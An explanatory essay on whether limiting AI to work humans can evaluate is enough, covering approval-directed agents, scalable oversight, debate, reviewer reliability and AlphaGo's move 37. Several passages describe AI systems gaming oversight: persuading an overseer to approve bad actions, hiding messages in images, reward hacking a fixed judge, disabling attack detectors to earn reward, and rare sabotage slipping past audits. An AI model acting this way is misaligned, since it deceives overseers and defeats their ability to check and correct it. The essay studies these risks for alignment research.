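# Whether AI work that humans can evaluate is enough for the benefits sought from advanced AI

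## The question and where it comes from

Human-evaluable work is work that some human process, with or without tools, can judge reliably enough to act on. A bridge design that engineers can check and a drug that passes its clinical trials are both human-evaluable, even if nobody knows how the drug works. But the drug doesn't meet the stricter standard of being comprehensible, which requires that a human be able to follow the reasons.

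As AI systems grow more capable, they will probably become able to do some work that humans cannot evaluate. The people in charge could let them do it anyway, or could limit them to work that humans can evaluate and give up the rest. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, have long argued about how much this limit would give up.

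The benefits sought are scientific (proofs, medicines, materials), economic (cheaper software, better-run companies, faster growth) and protective. The protective benefit is that AI could do alignment research itself, which matters to people who doubt that humans alone can do enough of it in time. A mediocre logistics plan wastes money, but a safety method that looks sound and isn't could do far more damage, since people would rely on it when they deploy the next, stronger system.

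### Approval-directed agents

In December 2014 Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, proposed a kind of AI he called approval-directed. The agent estimates how its overseer (the person or group whose judgment counts) would rate each available action after thinking it over at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, the overseer rates an action only now and then, and the agent learns to predict the other ratings. Such an agent has no outcome of its own to pursue, whereas most people writing about AI safety at the time assumed that a powerful AI would pursue some outcome, and asked how to make sure people would like it.

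The overseer's ratings have to reflect the stakes. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, the agent expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for going round, so it drives across. It goes round only if the overseer rates a detour nearly as high as a safe crossing and rates driving onto a collapsing bridge extremely low.

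Christiano preferred an approval-directed agent to one with a goal partly because the overseer's job is smaller. Someone who writes down a goal for a very powerful AI must, in the extreme, be able to judge how good any future of the world would be, whereas someone who rates actions only has to judge which next step looks best. He also expected the mistakes to be milder. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the error, since correction would interfere with the goal. An approval-directed agent with a bored, careless overseer just does lacklustre work until somebody notices. It also looks for flaws in its own design if the overseer would like it to.

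Readers objected that an agent which searches through enough actions will eventually find one whose description persuades the overseer to approve it. Christiano proposed applying approval to the agent's internal steps as well. The agent would run a calculation because the overseer would approve of running it, and the overseer would not approve of a search for ways to fool them. This answer is coherent, but training such an agent would be difficult.

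### The worry about the overseer

The drawback of this design is that the overseer's judgment limits the agent. The agent acts only on what looks good to itself and what it predicts would look good to the overseer, so Christiano put the quality of its decisions at the lower of the two abilities. In chess, such an agent plays the moves its overseer would think are good, which are not always good moves. If the agent turns out to be cleverer than anyone expected, its decisions don't improve.

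Christiano's remedy was to scale up the overseer and the agent together. A person who thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than the same person thinking at normal speed. That agent then helps the person judge its successor, and so on. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he described the mature form of this plan, called iterated amplification. At each stage of training, the human uses several copies of the current AI as assistants, and he hoped that together they would always stay smarter than the AI they are training. By the end, he said, the human's role becomes "kind of minimal". Whether the result still counts as human judgment depends on who or what one accepts as an evaluator, since a lone person, an expert, an institution and a person with tools can judge very different things.

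In the same interview, Christiano illustrated the worry with an AI that proposes a way to build a particle accelerator and backs it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The humans can approve the proposal and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand the argument. If they refuse, he said, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

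Making the overseer smarter doesn't fully solve this problem. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, describes how a strong overseer can misjudge a weaker agent because the agent may have had thoughts while producing its answer that the overseer never had. For example, an agent might solve a sudoku and hand over only part of the solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but if the puzzle has many solutions, the overseer's own will mostly disagree with the fragment, so it can't show whether the fragment is correct. Or the overseer might want pictures of cats with no messages hidden in the pixels, but have no way to tell whether a picture contains one.

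A comment on the entry distinguishes these cases. The sudoku agent can prove its point by showing the whole grid, so the overseer only needs to reward it for doing so. There is no short proof that a picture is clean. There is sometimes a short proof that it isn't, but an agent seeking a high rating has no reason to provide it. So whether the overseer can judge a piece of work depends partly on what evidence can be provided with it.

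### The generation-evaluation gap

Christiano's limit comes from the overseer's ability to judge work. People can judge a great deal that they could never make, so an approval-directed agent can still do better than its overseer. The generation-evaluation gap is the difference between how hard it is to produce good work and how hard it is to recognise it (many papers write "verification" for "evaluation").

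In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, relied heavily on the idea that evaluating work is often easier than producing it. His examples were that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose a smartphone they couldn't build. A formal analogue in computer science is the widely held belief that P differs from NP, which would mean that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. There are exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than verifying a signature. Leike claimed that most of the things people care about here, including academic research, are easier to evaluate than to produce.

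Researchers have measured the gap inside language models. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define it as the quality of the answer a model picks from N of its own attempts, minus the average quality of a single attempt. They had small models write several stories to one prompt, compare them in pairs and choose the one that won most often. A stronger model preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time from N = 2 onwards, and the advantage grew with N. In frontier mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions step by step. On all but a few problems, the share of steps the models judged correctly was larger than the share they had got right when solving the problem.

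The gap between checking and producing isn't fixed, though. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish a factual gap (recognising a name is easier than recalling it), a computational one (checking a solution can be easier than finding it, as in P versus NP) and an aesthetic one (admiring Shakespeare is easier than writing like him). They trained eight open models on invented facts. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, but the gap mostly closed with more training. When the researchers changed a fact, the models switched to producing the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well, so they were worse at checking than at producing.

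In all these experiments, a model checks its own work, which is quite different from a person checking the work of a more capable AI. People also disagree about whether checking is still easier than producing when the producer is optimising to get past the checker. But where checking is easier, an AI limited to work its overseer can evaluate can still go beyond anything the overseer could have produced.

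### A small formal frame

Let *A* be the set of actions an AI could take. Each action *a* has a true value *V(a)*, which is how good it really is by the overseer's own standards, and a judged value *J(a)*, which is what the overseer concludes with whatever help is available. The evaluable set *E* contains the actions on which the two nearly agree:

*E* = { *a* in *A* : |*J(a)* − *V(a)*| ≤ ε }, with ε a small margin of error.

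Approval is a good guide inside *E* because the action with the highest *J* there is at most 2ε worse than the truly best one. The shortfall reaches 2ε if the overseer overrates the first action by ε and underrates the second by ε. There is no such bound outside *E*. In this frame, a ceiling is a rule that the AI may take only actions in *E*. The generation-evaluation gap applies whenever the best action in *E* is better than the best action the overseer could have thought of alone.

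Here is an invented example, numbers included. Engineers ask an AI to design a battery for a power grid, and four designs are possible.

| Design | True value *V* | Judged value *J* | In *E*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human design | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Best design the engineers can judge correctly | 40 | 40 | yes |
| Best design of all, which looks poor | 70 | 5 | no |
| Harmful design, which looks excellent | −100 | 90 | no |

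Without AI, the engineers get a design worth 10. With an AI under the ceiling, they get one worth 40. Perfect judges could lift the ceiling and pick the design worth 70, so they would do 30 better without it. But these engineers make mistakes, and if they lift the ceiling and let the AI take whichever design they rate highest, it takes one that they rate at 90 but that is actually worth −100. They therefore do 140 better with the ceiling than without it.

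Lifting the ceiling never gets these engineers the design worth 70, because they judge it to be worth only 5. To get it, they must either become better judges or stop judging and trust the AI. Suppose they trust the AI, and it gives them the best design with probability 1 − *p* and the harmful one with probability *p*. The expected value is then 70 − 170*p*, which drops below 40 once *p* passes about 18%. If the harmful design were worth −1000 instead, the break-even point would be just under 3%. So a good part of the disagreement about ceilings is about how likely a harmful result is and how bad it would be.

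The example makes the ceiling look easier to reach than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the engineers know which designs belong to *E*. The harmful design isn't labelled, and Leike treats knowing when to trust one's own assisted judgment as a core open problem. Cautious engineers might reject every unfamiliar design, including the one worth 40 as well as the dangerous one. But *E* can grow. Running a prototype successfully for a year might bring the best design into *E*, although the same test would miss a fault that takes ten years to appear.

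*E* can also shrink under pressure, and the story-writing experiments include a mild version of the fooled judge. When Motwani and colleagues trained a small model against a fixed judge with a fixed list of criteria, the judge's scores climbed almost to the maximum, but the stories showed no consistent improvement over the untrained model's. This is reward hacking: scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted. Quality stalled but did not fall to −100. Better evaluation improved quality, at least for short fiction. When the judge compared stories in pairs and a new criterion was added every hundred steps, the model kept improving past a thousand steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

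### Three positions

One position is that work humans can evaluate is enough. People who hold it can accept that a design worth 70 exists but say that such designs are rare, or that a design worth 40 is already enough to cure the disease or run the grid. Leike sorts tasks into levels. Humans can judge level one work alone, and can judge level two work with an AI assistant whose own work they can check, such as one that points out bugs in a program. When an audience member asked why not build only systems that stay at level two, he agreed that "level two would get us very far".

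Others think AI work that humans can evaluate is not enough, for two reasons. The first is an absolute loss. As in the particle accelerator example, some discoveries would never be made because nobody could approve the steps. The second is a loss relative to rivals. If one company or country accepts plans it can't judge and the plans work, more careful ones fall behind and perhaps can't defend themselves. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that people can't go slowly because others aren't going slowly. He added that even without rivals, many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical, simply to be richer the next year, and guessed that the problem would then be perhaps a third as large.

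The remaining position is that evaluable work is enough for some benefits, or for a limited period. A field with quick, reliable tests might lose almost nothing by using only work that humans can evaluate, while a field that relies on expert opinion loses a lot. The period matters because better AI raises the value of the best design it can produce, and human judgment may or may not keep up. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for a version of this position for AI safety in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He would first automate the alignment research that experiments and formal methods can check, then use the results to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research, which those methods can't check. He allows that this could fail even if every step goes well, because no amount of research at the level of the best human experts might be enough to make a superintelligent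 system safe.

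## Who evaluates: one person, an expert, an institution, a person with tools

The set *E* of actions that an overseer can judge correctly depends on who the overseer is. Of the four battery designs, a shopper might correctly judge only the ordinary one. An electrical engineer can also judge the design worth 40, and a standards body that runs prototypes for a year might recognise the one worth 70. An engineer with an AI that lists each design's weak points might catch the harmful one in an afternoon. All of these count as humans evaluating AI work, so two people who disagree about whether evaluable work is enough may have different evaluators in mind.

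One person, an expert, an institution, and a person with tools should be considered separately as evaluators because they differ greatly in cost and fail in different ways. The later ones in this list aren't better at everything.

### One person

The simplest evaluator is a person without special training who reads an AI's answer for a few minutes and rates it. Developers train chatbots partly on such ratings, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters pick the better of two answers, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely.

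*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgments from 416 people, who earned $15 for a session of about an hour. They rated 3,957 items, including factual questions, conversations in which an AI might be lying, and plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. The most common answer among three raters was right for 62.5% of all items and for 89.7% of the detailed plans that were unsafe. The researchers deliberately made the set hard by leaving out datasets on which AI models scored 70% or more.

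The generation-evaluation gap appears in people as well as in AI models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave 32 university graduates high-school maths questions of moderate difficulty. The graduates answered 66% correctly when working alone and 82.5% when they instead answered after comparing two other participants' solutions. Part of this gain comes from seeing several attempts, because a majority vote among five people working separately scored almost the same.

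Raters typically fail by deferring to the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI model was right most of the time but not always, then asked them to assess its answers. Participants who researched the answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate study, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a newer one would probably write more persuasive wrong answers.

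### An expert

An expert can judge work that an ordinary rater can't follow, such as a research paper. Some of the best evidence on how reliably experts do this comes from NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisit an experiment they ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. They randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and sent each paper to two separate committees of at least three reviewers.

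Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Two committees deciding at random, while accepting the conference's usual share of papers, would have disagreed on about 36%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), and about half of the accepted papers would again have changed with new reviewers. Only estimates exist for more recent years. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) simulated pairs of committees for 2017 to 2025, using 134,912 public reviews from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and estimated disagreement at 20–25%. That may be slightly low, since in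 one check against the 2021 experiment the method gave 21.9% when the real figure was 26.6%.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to individual reviewers. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as

*score* = *f<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>* + *ε<sub>ij</sub>*,

where *f<sub>i</sub>* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b<sub>j</sub>* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *ε<sub>ij</sub>* is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. When they fitted the model to about 6,000 scores, the variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. So once they had corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

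Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers. They found no significant correlation among 414 accepted papers. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did have more citations. Citations are a flawed measure of quality, but Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. That weakness would be acceptable in an overseer whose main job is to stop bad work, but serious in one who has to choose the best of many plausible proposals, as an approval-directed agent's overseer does.

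Experts agree more when the question is narrower. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or social scientists assessed 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science against a fixed list of criteria, including whether the study was feasible and whether its method could support a causal claim. Their average agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the two NeurIPS committees of 2014 was about 0.33. The comparison is rough, because one figure is for individuals and the other for committees, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from asking whether a paper is good rather than whether it has a specific fault. The NeurIPS study *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* reports that even co-authors disagree about their own papers, and suggests that judging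 a paper's quality may have "no objectively right answer".

### An institution

An institution combines many people's judgments under fixed rules, and it can gather evidence that no single expert has. Peer review pools the opinions of several experts. An auditor checks a sample of a company's records, along with the controls that are supposed to keep the rest accurate. A regulator can demand evidence from the applicant, wait for a trial to finish, and withdraw its approval years later. In the Delphi method, experts answer a question anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers, usually over several rounds.

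Pooling judgments reduces the errors that individuals make independently, but not the errors they all share. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on their number of references. The committees would agree perfectly and still choose the wrong papers. *APRES* (2026) reports that review committees of AI models can be significantly more consistent than human ones. They may also be more accurate, but consistency alone doesn't show that.

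Audits can also miss misbehaviour that is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and an auditor who recognises harm perfectly checks 500 at random. The auditor has about a 5% chance of finding even one harmful action. If the AI made mistakes in a tenth of its actions, the same audit would find around 50. Random sampling is therefore useful for measuring ordinary sloppiness, but it will probably miss rare sabotage unless the auditor has some indication of where to look.

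Evaluation by institutions also takes a lot of labor and time. In 2014 NeurIPS needed 1,474 reviewers and about 6,000 reviews to judge 1,678 papers. If an AI system wrote a thousand papers a week, reviewing them would take that much work roughly every twelve days.

### A person with an AI critic

People have always used instruments to judge things, but the newer ones are AI systems. Scalable oversight means using such tools to help humans judge work they couldn't judge alone. The simplest tool is a critic, which *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes as a model trained to write out possible flaws in a piece of work so that a human or AI judge can assess it more easily.

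Suppose an AI writes a long program, and a second AI reports that line 812 fails when the input is empty. A person can check the report by reading a few lines or running the program on an empty input, without searching the whole program for faults. They then rate the program accordingly. Developers can use the rating to train the first AI, and can train the second AI by rewarding reports that the person confirms.

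If judging a solution is easier than writing one, judging a criticism may also be easier than finding the flaw. Wen and colleagues tested this with the same graduates and harder maths questions. Alone, the graduates answered 43.75% correctly. Their score rose to 68.75% when they read two solutions by Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight AI model, and to 70.31% when they also read two critiques of those solutions by the same model. It fell to 65.62% when critiques of the critiques were added.

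Most of the gain came from reading the solutions. The critiques added 1.6 points, which would be one question on a test of 64, the size of the study's other question sets. Critiques helped more on an English exam with a smaller model, where accuracy rose from 59.38% to 67.19%. In both cases, people who read the critiques were more accurate than the critiques themselves, which were right 61.72% of the time. This is encouraging for oversight because it means people weren't just copying the critic. The study used small question sets and models that are now well behind the best.

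A critic can also narrow what people notice. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four reviewers rated a machine learning paper from one AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to show which ratings were better. But if reviewers all read the same critique, their errors are no longer independent, so having several reviewers helps less.

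### Debate between two AIs

Nobody contradicts a lone critic, so its mistakes and omissions may go unnoticed. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 partly to add an opponent who would point them out. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question and respond to each other's arguments for a few rounds. A judge who knows less than either AI picks the winner, and training rewards it. If lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, honest debaters will win more often, and training will push both AIs toward honesty. The debaters will narrow their dispute to a few points that the judge can check, so the judge doesn't need to master the whole subject.

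Sceptics reply that people fail to settle many debates between humans. The theorems that favour honesty show that it is one winning strategy under certain assumptions, but training may find another. Another objection is that debate mishandles correlated evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives debate some support. Its five experiments tested 507 people on technologies that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one. In the debate condition, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three short turns, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general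 topic.

Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one, and participants could question it. Their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is no real change. So having a second AI argue the other side seems to matter. Still, random guessing would score 50%, and an overseer who is right 57.6% of the time can't safely approve much. When the researchers kept only judgments made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right, but only 27.6% of the judgments remained.

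Groups did slightly better. A vote weighted by confidence reached 65.3% accuracy, while discussion barely changed human judges' accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after). Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, where discussion produced conformity. In panels of three copies of one model, judges who were alone in being right switched their answer 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for judges who were alone in being wrong. In panels of different models, judges who were alone in being wrong switched more often. The Delphi method keeps answers anonymous to guard against pressure to conform.

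Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI would be much cheaper, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that, on claims about COVID-19, AI judges imitating particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

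The bigger uncertainty is what happens as the debaters improve. Engels and colleagues tested four oversight games in 2025, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts that debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. The paper also cites earlier work in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. Whether *E* keeps growing depends on which of these effects is larger.

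### Where assistance helps and where it harms

Average accuracy can hide how assistance affects raters. Shi and colleagues compared raters working alone with raters who had one of two kinds of help. In the first, Claude Sonnet supplied three candidate answers with reasons, in random order, and the rater chose one. In the second, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

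| Accuracy of three-person vote, without help → with help | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Pre-filled parts (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items that the model alone got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% → 81.2% | 89.7% → 84.9% |

Assistance hardly changed raters' overall accuracy, but it changed which items they got wrong. Assisted raters did better where the model was right, by 7.3 and 11.5 points, and much worse where it was wrong. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of all items. Unassisted raters could have corrected it on another 12.7%, but assisted raters on only about 7%. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet and the unassisted raters would have given 78.0% accuracy, far higher than either alone. None of the automatic methods for choosing between them consistently came close to that.

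The effect varied by subject. Both kinds of help improved accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. Candidate answers cut accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions, where the assistant couldn't search the web, and by 6.2 points on a set about lying. When the model's top answer was wrong and a correct one was also listed, raters seldom chose the correct one (11% of the time on the lying set). On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had pre-filled 96% of the parts, so raters had little to do except approve. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they don't prove that the help caused the differences.

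Assistance seems to work better when it gives people something to check than when it gives them a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters relied on AI more sensibly when they saw search results and evidence without the model's conclusion. They also suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them any advice.

### Evaluating without understanding

Any of these evaluators can approve work they don't understand, such as the drug that passes its trials. Evaluators can also understand work that they can evaluate only weakly. The NeurIPS reviewers could presumably follow most of the papers they read, but they still couldn't agree on which were good.

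Under Christiano's plan for approval-directed agents, an overseer who approves only actions they understand will reject any that work for reasons they can't identify. A smarter overseer may not solve this, because by the time they understand one such action, a more capable agent will have found others they don't understand.

A reader suggested to Christiano that the overseer could approve an action after seeing that its results were good, without having to state a reason. Christiano replied that approval based on results alone brings back a danger, since the agent may know that the action merely looks good. In his example, someone wants an AI to protect a computer network and rewards it whenever no attack shows up. The AI can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have detected them, and the record of results looks the same either way.

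The reader also asked whether overseers would make the same mistakes if they chose the actions themselves. Christiano thought they wouldn't, because people who make sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work, unless they get lucky or run a very powerful search. Such a search is dangerous for the same reason. He conceded that people sometimes trust an action because similar ones have worked before. He considered this kind of reasoning too important to give up, and thought it could bring the danger back even when the overseer never waits for results. The reader then pointed out that the same reasoning can mislead a person who has no AI. Somebody who tries many defences may find one that fools their own detector, see that the alarms have stopped, and keep using it.

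That seems right, though a powerful search would probably find such tricks far more often than a person would. Results can substitute for understanding when they show what matters soon enough and the AI can't gain by interfering with the measurement. A drug's chemistry doesn't change because the drug is in a trial, but an AI trained on the alarm record has a reason to alter that record.

### When assisted judgment stops being human

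As tools improve, a person may end up approving whatever the tool recommends without judging the work themselves. One test of whether people are still evaluating the work is whether a human could discover that the tool was wrong. A calculator passes, since anyone can redo the sum by hand or on another calculator. A program that checks mathematical proofs also passes if somebody can independently write a second checker. An AI adviser fails if the only way to check its advice is to ask the same adviser again.

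Researchers can measure this by giving people work with errors that the tool misses and comparing how many they find with and without the tool. Shi and colleagues' figures come close to such a measurement. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% is a partial failure, because the assisted raters still corrected some of the model's errors, though far fewer.

When people use an AI model's suggestions to evaluate it, their judgments can partly repeat the model's own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) had 410 people label texts, some of them with suggestions from a model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels closer to the model's. The model then appeared much more accurate when scored against these labels than against labels from people who had worked alone. Anyone who relied on the assisted labels would have concluded that human reviewers had confirmed the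 model's quality.

A tool that passes the test on today's errors may still fail on those of a more capable AI, which could be harder to find than any that researchers know how to plant. Discovering that a tool was wrong is also of little use if people have already taken the action it recommended and can't undo it. A tool that fails the test may still be worth using. If it is wrong once in ten thousand cases and its mistakes do little harm, people can sensibly follow it without checking. They are then trusting the AI rather than evaluating its work, so the relevant odds are those for the engineers who let the AI choose the battery.

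## Go: strong moves that experts could not judge in advance

In the board game Go, researchers can compare what experts thought of a machine's move with how good the move was. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Today's programs play far better than any human, so they can estimate the true value *V* of a move years after human players gave their judgment *J*.

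### Move 37

AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, combined two neural networks with a search. One network learned to pick out promising moves, first from human games and then from games against itself. The other estimated each side's chance of winning from a given position. Before each move, AlphaGo explored many possible continuations, concentrating on those the networks rated highly, and played the move that did best in this search. Its designers couldn't predict its moves. Wikipedia's article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of them as calling the moves "much better than we, as Go players, could come up with".

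In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a black stone diagonally above a white one, on the fifth line from the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally make it closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent take a lot of territory underneath. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a human choosing the move at 1 in 10,000.

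Expert opinion of the move changed quickly. A commenter in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* recalls that the match commentators first suspected a misclick, then said they didn't understand the move, then said it was known to be bad, and finally said it might have merit. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier and was now advising its developers. He was also puzzled at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how the move worked with the 18 black stones already on the board.

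Later analysis supports AlphaGo's move. KataGo, a stronger open-source program, would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same move, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). This is strong evidence but not proof, since KataGo makes mistakes too. In *Analysing KataGo* (2024), KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of endgame matches against a program that calculates the exact result.

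### Whether human approval would have prevented it

In 2025 Daniel Filan, host of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, discussed move 37 with David Lindner of Google DeepMind. Lindner had helped write *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, which proposes training an AI on an overseer's approval of each step instead of on later results. *MONA* presents move 37 as a move whose worth no human overseer could have predicted. Lindner told Filan that this kind of training would, in a sense, have prevented AlphaGo from playing it.

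Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought the move was a poor example. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played it, and the video shows him thinking hard about it when he came back, instead of treating it as a blunder. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand it after studying it for a while. Filan doubted that a 5-dan amateur (good, but much weaker than a professional) would have rated the move highly, but thought a top professional in 2016 might have. Lindner accepted that a team of experts debating the move might have approved it.

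Neither the figure of 1 in 10,000 nor the players' reactions settle whether experts could have judged the move in advance. The figure is the probability that a human would choose the move, and people can recognise good moves they would never have thought of. As for the reactions, Filan conceded that people who took the move seriously still didn't see why it had to be the best one, and a program trained on approval plays whichever move gets the highest rating.

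Suppose, with invented numbers, that professionals gave Black a 52% chance of winning after a conventional move and 50% after move 37, when the true figures were 52% and 55%. The program, relying on their estimates, would play the conventional move, even though the professionals considered move 37 reasonable. Giving up three percentage points of winning chance is a small loss, but such losses could add up over the hundred or so moves each player makes. Professionals who distrust strange moves are sometimes right, though. Filan pointed out that modern programs rate move 37 as a good move, but not all of AlphaGo's other odd moves.

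Some opening moves are better examples of what people can't judge at a glance. AI programs have overturned much of what players believed about openings, and Filan described how a human comes to accept one of the programs' moves. At first the move looks bad because there seems to be an obvious reply. The program answers that reply with something the human hadn't considered. After this happens twice more, the human realises that the obvious reply wasn't so good and the original move was better than it looked. Filan estimated that looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to see this, in a game that typically lasts about 200.

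Ten moves still allow 59,049 lines of play if each player has three plausible choices at every turn. Someone who can test a specific objection against the program and see its reply only has to follow a few of them. People can also simplify the resulting position. DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, a commentary on the fifth game, describes how the Chinese professional Nie Weiping confirmed one of AlphaGo's opening judgments. He played out a variation, imagined the board without four white stones and the four corresponding black ones, and concluded that White was ahead.

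### Training a program on an amateur's approval

Filan suggested an experiment to find out how much a program loses by learning only from human approval. The overseer would be a player of about 5-dan amateur strength or, more conveniently, an existing program that plays at that level, and its estimates of who is winning would serve as the approval. Researchers would train a new program to play the moves the overseer rates highest, then measure how far the new program surpasses the overseer.

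The result is hard to predict because two effects oppose each other. The new program would find many moves that an amateur overlooks but would like if shown them. It would also find moves that the amateur overrates, and enough of these could make it weaker than its overseer. The experiment would therefore show how much of Go lies inside the evaluable set *E* for a 5-dan player, and how much harm the errors outside it cause.

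Filan also proposed a variant in which the amateur looks some moves ahead before giving a rating. An overseer who could look ahead to the end of every possible game would judge perfectly, so the interesting question is how much each extra move of look-ahead adds to the program's strength. Filan made no prediction. Lindner expected approval-trained programs to miss some exceptionally good moves, but thought that with a good approval signal they might still become significantly better than any human. Both considered the experiment feasible because open-source versions of AlphaGo exist, though it would need a lot of computing power.

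In related tests, Farquhar and colleagues found that agents learned better behaviour when the overseer's approval was more far-sighted, but that even noisy approval could work well. This is encouraging for overseers who make random mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about Go because the test environments were very simple. Two had only two steps per task, and in the third an agent moved blocks on a small grid. An agent in such an environment has little room to become much cleverer than its overseer.

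### What Go players learned from the programs

The judgment of professionals isn't fixed, and they have had strong programs to study with since 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured how their play changed. They took more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game, and had KataGo choose its own move in every position. The quality score of a human move is

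100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move),

so a move that KataGo considers as good as its own scores 100%. Quality improved little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017.

Players also became more inventive. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence not previously seen in their records. Players made this new move earlier in the game after the programs appeared. New moves also improved more than other moves did. In the earlier period, new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. By the later period, other moves had improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

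Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves, but Shin and colleagues give several reasons to think they did more. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining 60% improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer follow any earlier sequence of moves. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, and it relies on KataGo's evaluations to measure the quality of moves.

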